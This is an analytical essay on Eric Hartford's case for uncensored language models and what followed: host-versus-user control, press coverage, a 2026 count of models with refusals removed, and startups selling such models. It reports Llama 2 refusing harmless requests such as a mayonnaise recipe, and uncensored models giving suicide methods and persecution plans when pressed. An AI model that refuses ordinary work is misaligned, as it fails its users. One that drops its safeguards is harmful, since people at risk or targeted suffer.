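Suppose a Catholic service and Planned Parenthood run the same model, and a woman writes to each that she is eight weeks pregnant and unsure what to do. The Catholic service has instructed the model to discuss prenatal care, adoption and financial help, and to say openly that it doesn't advise on abortion. Planned Parenthood has instructed it to cover abortion as well, including where she could legally get one. Each organisation gets the service it wants without persuading the other. The woman can't change either set of instructions, but she can choose between the services.

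Now suppose she adds that she has a sharp pain on one side and feels faint. These can be signs of an ectopic pregnancy, which may kill her, and both services ought to tell her to get emergency care. Hartford's scheme leaves this to each host. A careless host might limit the model to approved topics and leave out emergencies, which is a reason to have a few values beneath every layer.

Each organisation can enforce its layers on users because it runs the model on machines it controls. Anyone who has the model's parameters can run it without those layers. For example, a volunteer at the Catholic service who downloads the same model at home doesn't get the charity's instructions and filters with it, and can leave off any add-on.

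A publisher also cannot recall a file that other people have copied. *FBI warning* (2026), a bureau notice reprinted by the Salina Post, describes the case of ARTEX, an open-source attack tool that works with language models. Its developer took down the original in October 2026, but copies and modified versions kept spreading.

Hartford's critics face the same difficulty, because an owner can also train away the refusals that a maker built in. Doing so takes some skill and effort, but once somebody publishes the retrained model, everyone else can download it. Publishing an uncensored model therefore matters much more than altering one in private.

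### Who is in charge

Hartford never fully settles whose wishes should prevail. He argues in the essay that groups deserve their own models and that a computer's owner is entitled to its obedience, but he also lets whoever builds the alignment layer choose the values. A few months later, he told 404 Media that the choice of alignment was "up to the person hosting the service". A later model, *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, is marketed to businesses and described as giving control to "the system owner".

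When someone runs a model alone at home, the owner, the host and the user are the same person, so there is no conflict. Once a host has customers, the host and the user are different people. The woman who writes to the Catholic service is a user, and the host has decided which of her questions the model will answer. She may want an answer without an argument, but Hartford's third reason doesn't help her, because the computer isn't hers. By the same reasoning, OpenAI may refuse any request it likes on its own servers.

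Most of what Hartford says fits the reading that whoever runs the machine should decide. That would let both the home user and the charity decide, but it would give no say to a group whose members have neither a suitable machine nor a sympathetic host.

OpenAI ranks the parties differently. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the rules for how its models should behave, calls the assistant "a tool designed to empower users and developers", which sounds rather like Hartford. These developers build services on OpenAI's models, so they correspond roughly to his hosts. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide from UCSF, lists OpenAI's root rules as the highest authority, followed by system instructions, the developer's instructions and finally the user's.

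OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that developers and users can't override a fairly small set of hard rules but can change a larger set of defaults. The hard rules take priority over a user's request for help making a bomb, but the model should generally go along with a request for a roast, despite a default against abuse. In 2023, Hartford tested his finished model by asking it to insult him, and he showed ChatGPT refusing. He wanted cruder language than a roast requires, though.

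OpenAI and Hartford both put the host above the user and would let many values vary from one service to another. They disagree about whether the maker should keep a few rules that no host can remove. The cases of Muah.AI and the woman with the sharp pain are reasons to think it should. OpenAI can enforce such rules on ChatGPT because it keeps the parameters on its own servers. The maker of an open-weight model can only make its rules harder to remove.

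## How the essay spread and what followed

### The models came first

Hartford's models had admirers before he published the essay. A week earlier, on 8 May 2023, the Hugging Face user Delcos (2023) told him in *You're doing gods work son* that he was "maybe even the best".

Another user opened a discussion thread, *Legal issue(s)*, to complain that Hartford had no right to distribute one of his models because the file contained Meta's intellectual property. People who altered LLaMA could avoid this problem by publishing a delta, a file that holds only the differences from the original and is useless without a copy of LLaMA. Hartford had published the full model. He replied that Meta would be sending takedown notices if it objected, but that he had meant to post a delta "out of respect, not legal obligation". He promised to switch that day and thanked the user for the warning.

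Another user pointed out that dozens or hundreds of similar models had drawn no complaint, and concluded that the complainant really objected to the removal of refusals. The same user alleged that the complainant had emailed personal threats to Hartford, but the emails do not appear in the thread. Others posted insults. A Hugging Face employee closed the issue because of the personal attacks and said the company was still investigating the original report.

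The complaint had some substance, whatever its motive. Someone later noticed that the model's page listed its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, although Meta's licence for LLaMA did not allow it. The reply, evidently Hartford's, was "My bad, I'll fix it (sorry!)".

### From a blog to the national press

Hartford was explaining and defending something that hobbyists already did. He begins the essay by saying that he is publishing it because many people have asked how he made his models, and he links to four of the models before making any argument. He also acknowledges that others had already worked on uncensoring Vicuna, and that he rewrote their script to suit WizardLM.

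The complaint behind the essay was also familiar by then. On 7 May, ekj (2023), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, distinguished two kinds of restraint on AI in *Much ado about censored*. The first is holding AI back to prevent runaway self-improvement, and the second is ChatGPT's refusal of topics that might upset an American corporation's shareholders. The reader thought good open-source models would limit the second kind, which is the kind Hartford's essay is concerned with.

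The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert criticised the trend on 7 June in Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*, though he did not argue that uncensored models should not exist. He complained that the popular leaderboards for open models measured helpfulness and ignored potential harm. He cited one of Hartford's models, Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, as a release that came with a warning about harmful output but no remedy. Lambert expected people to build products on such models anyway once they were good enough. He wanted the leaderboards to add tests of bias, fairness or alignment. He also wanted more red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model. At the time, private companies did almost all of this work.

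Lambert accepted part of Hartford's technical case. He wrote that the uncensored Wizard models did better than the originals on automated tests of helpfulness, and that Anthropic also made a helpful model first and then trained it to be harmless. Composable alignment requires the same order. But open-source developers had taken only the first step, and Lambert doubted that uncensoring was in the spirit of Anthropic's work. His criticism seems fair, because the essay recommends adding a layer of values but gives instructions only for removing one.

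One of Lambert's readers replied that it was already too late for control, because anyone who disliked a harmlessness ranking would publish their models elsewhere. The reader also saw little overlap between their own idea of harm and that of Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. This is close to Hartford's first reason, but it barely weakens Lambert's proposal, because nobody has to change a model in response to a published score, and people who disagree about harm can consult different scores.

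National coverage came in July, when The New York Times ran a feature by Stuart A. Thompson. The First Amendment Coalition lists it under 3 July and summarises it as a story about unrestricted chatbots and the fear that they would spread child pornography, hate and lies. An excerpt in Hot Air's *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023) shows that the feature quoted Hartford's remarks about ownership and control. Hot Air's commentator granted that Hartford probably knew what his own model could do, but asked whether other users would know to double-check its answers, even though a conservative commentary site might have been expected to side with him. The commentator also mocked the idea that chatbots have a right to free speech, though Hartford never claimed they did.

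Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, gave MSNBC a more specific warning that week. According to the First Amendment Coalition, he said people could easily retrain an uncensored chatbot to tell a particular story, and that campaigns which once produced thousands of lies a day might produce billions. The danger is real, but it comes from open-weight models in general, because anyone able to retrain an uncensored model for propaganda can retrain an ordinary one too.

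### Spicy mayonnaise

Hartford's most useful supporter was probably Ollama, which makes a program for running models on a home computer. On 1 August 2023 the company published a guide, *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally*, that called the essay "popular" and "a great read". In it, Ollama put the same five questions to Meta's new chat model, Llama 2, and to an uncensored version.

Llama 2 refused all five requests. It would not give a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo", on the grounds that extremely spicy condiments are unsafe. It would not identify the source of "God created the heavens and the earth", because naming a religious text might offend someone, or say who would win a boxing match between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had done its own safety training, so ChatGPT's answers can't be the main cause of these refusals. Hartford's explanation for refusals was therefore already becoming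 dated, although examples like these strengthened his complaint about them.

The uncensored version answered everything, but not always well. It correctly attributed the quotation to Genesis 1:1. Its recipe for dangerously spicy mayonnaise contained only a pinch of cayenne pepper and an optional teaspoon of hot sauce. Asked how to make Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller acetaminophen, it described mixing acetaminophen with aspirin, caffeine and an antihistamine. This answer is wrong and could hurt someone who believed it. Llama 2's refusal to answer that question was needlessly stern, but less harmful than a confident false answer. Ollama printed the two answers without comment and ended with a one-line warning that uncensored models "carry their own risk".

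### The venture capital grant

Later that year Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, announced grants for open-source AI developers, including Hartford. He told 404 Media that the firm had paid for the computing needed to finish Dolphin, his open version of a Microsoft model called Orca. The firm did not disclose the amount. It took no stake and, according to Hartford, had no control over the project beyond deciding whether he should thank it when he released the model. It also planned a dinner for the recipients, hoping that some startup ideas would come out of it.

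The reporter then tested the models. When asked about suicide, Dolphin gave the warning and hotline number mentioned earlier, but it supplied methods once the reporter insisted. When asked for a plan to round up American Jews, it first explained what was wrong with the question, then offered some ideas when pressed. ChatGPT refused both requests. A warning may still help a person in crisis who stops there, but it doesn't keep the information from someone who asks again.

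A third question was why some races have lower IQs than others. ChatGPT refused to answer, and WizardLM-7B-Uncensored called the topic controversial but said there was "some evidence". Dolphin replied that science does not support the claim. Its answer was arguably the best of the three because it corrected the false premise. The two uncensored models came from the same maker but took opposite positions, so removing refusals doesn't determine what a model will say. These were single conversations, though, and another attempt might have gone differently.

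404 Media also interviewed Abeba Birhane, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation who studies racism and sexism in training data. Birhane thought the open datasets were bad but preferred them to OpenAI's because outsiders can at least examine them. This argument for openness doesn't depend on removing refusals. The article compared uncensored models to downloadable blueprints for 3D-printed guns and concluded that nobody knew what would happen once everyone had access to the models.

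### Why the essay travelled

Hartford published an argument, instructions and finished models together, so a reader who agreed with him could act on the argument the same day. At least two people, George Sung and Jarrad Hope, followed the instructions. They made the uncensored Llama 2 in Ollama's guide using "the process defined by Eric Hartford in his blog post", according to the model's page on Ollama. That page shows 1.4 million downloads, though the number of users may be much smaller, since one person can download the model several times. This is the clearest case of the essay itself having an effect.

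Journalists also clearly liked Hartford's phrasing. The Times used his lines on ownership, and 404 Media reprinted most of the toaster passage along with the one about Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. Readers need no technical knowledge to follow these passages. The quotations plausibly brought many people to the essay, but that is a guess.

The timing probably helped too. At the start of May, a Google researcher's memo had leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which meant that neither company had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. Hartford linked to it with the words "Even Google knows this is inevitable". The memo was about competition and didn't support his view that uncensored models are a good thing, but it made them look like part of a winning movement.

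Reporters may also have turned to Hartford because they needed someone to defend uncensored models. Many people who make these models publish only under user names, while Hartford used his own name, had worked at Microsoft and answered questions from the press. He also conceded that public chatbots should refuse some requests, which made him easier to quote in a mainstream newspaper than someone who opposed every safeguard. This explanation is an inference, as no journalist has given it as a reason.

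### How many uncensored models there are

The fullest count comes from a security company, 10a Labs. Its report, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, September 2026), covers models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, collected everything from 15 prolific publishers, and then used GPT-5 to sort the results.

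| Type of repository on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Blends of several models | 547 |
| Malicious training datasets | 178 |
| Total connected with removing safeguards | 12,360 |
| False matches | 5,367 |
| All candidates | 17,727 |

A compressed copy is a smaller version of a model that runs on an ordinary home computer. The total includes these copies, so it overstates the number of distinct models, and 3,471 is the better figure. That figure is approximate, because no person checked GPT-5's labels and the researchers didn't measure how often they were wrong.

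Other people repackaged each original model 2.4 times on average, which makes the models hard to withdraw. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of the people who produced originals published only one.

Producers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months to October 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase followed the release of a free tool that automates the removal of refusals. Producers used it to make more than half of the originals published in early 2026. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), by May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with the technique this tool uses, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR's figure is higher than the survey's count of originals, probably because it includes copies.

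Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the new tool appeared, and the researchers link it to Ollama, which had made the models easy to install. References to Ollama were three times as common as references to downloading directly from Hugging Face.

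General chatbots were the most common type of application, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools at 16% each. The researchers classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. This split should be treated with caution because there was no category for harmless applications, so even an innocent tool for sorting documents would be classed as ambiguous at best. The malicious category also included content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which might cover some fiction.

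Researchers have since made some of the measurements Lambert asked for. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. But this work appeared in research papers, mostly after the models were in wide use, whereas Lambert had wanted scores that people would see when choosing a model.

### How much of this is Hartford's doing

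The survey's figures start more than seven months after the essay was published, so they can't show whether the essay caused the growth that followed. The steepest rise came two and a half years later, with a technique that alters a finished model directly, whereas Hartford's essay describes retraining a base model on filtered examples.

A simpler explanation is also that developers now had a capable model to download. Fortune interviewed 18 AI developers and founders and reported that OpenAI first spurred the market for uncensored AI and that Meta's release of Llama then accelerated it. Hartford would have had nothing to retrain without such a model. Once it was available, and with refusals as silly as the one about mayonnaise, someone else would very likely have published similar instructions if he had not.

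Hartford's models have had a more visible effect than his argument. Garcia and colleagues found that the Dolphin family powered 499 of the 1,643 applications, or 30%. They attribute this mainly to Ollama, which offers Dolphin by default, and secondarily to how much Hartford has published. A developer may therefore pick Dolphin from a menu without having heard of the essay. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, also commissioned a version of Dolphin from Hartford, and other people made 73 further copies of that version.

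The survey also gives some reason to doubt that most people want uncensored models in order to escape American values. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed close to half. The researchers think producers choose Alibaba's Qwen models because they are widely used. If so, people remove refusals from whatever model is popular, regardless of its country of origin, which fits Hartford's complaint about blocked uses better than his complaint about American culture.

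### The idea in 2026

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool behind the recent surge, defends it much as Hartford defended his models. He told NPR, in the report carried by Michigan Public, that AI models are tools and that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He also argues, as Hartford's essay does not, that the powerful will have unrestricted models anyway, so denying them to everyone else would entrench their power. This is a serious point about who gets access, but removing refusals from a small model doesn't provide the better models and additional computers that give a large company much of its advantage.

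Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he worried less about the information the models gave than about their encouragement. Some of the altered models he had seen responded enthusiastically to a bomb plan, which could push an isolated person further. Weidmann's comparison of a model to a search engine misses this danger because a search engine doesn't praise the user's plan.

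The idea has also become a business. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup advertising AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026, it launched an altered version of a Chinese open-weight model for customers who want help with offensive cybersecurity and testing other AI systems. The company says its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

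The YouTuber Felix Kjellberg, known as PewDiePie, has taken up the cause as well. In October 2026 he presented Ajax, an assistant for home computers that he had altered to refuse less. Free Press Journal's *PewDiePie Says OpenAI Banned Him Twice While He Built Ajax* (2026) reports that he told viewers he still drew a line at content that causes harm to others or to oneself. Ajax was still unreleased on 3 October, when PCWPlus's *PewDiePie szerint kétszer is kitiltotta az OpenAI, miközben saját AI-t fejlesztett* reported that he had taken down the countdown to its launch and set no new date. Kjellberg says that OpenAI banned him twice while he was trying to use one of its models to produce training data. Hobbyists in 2023 had also used OpenAI's answers as training data.
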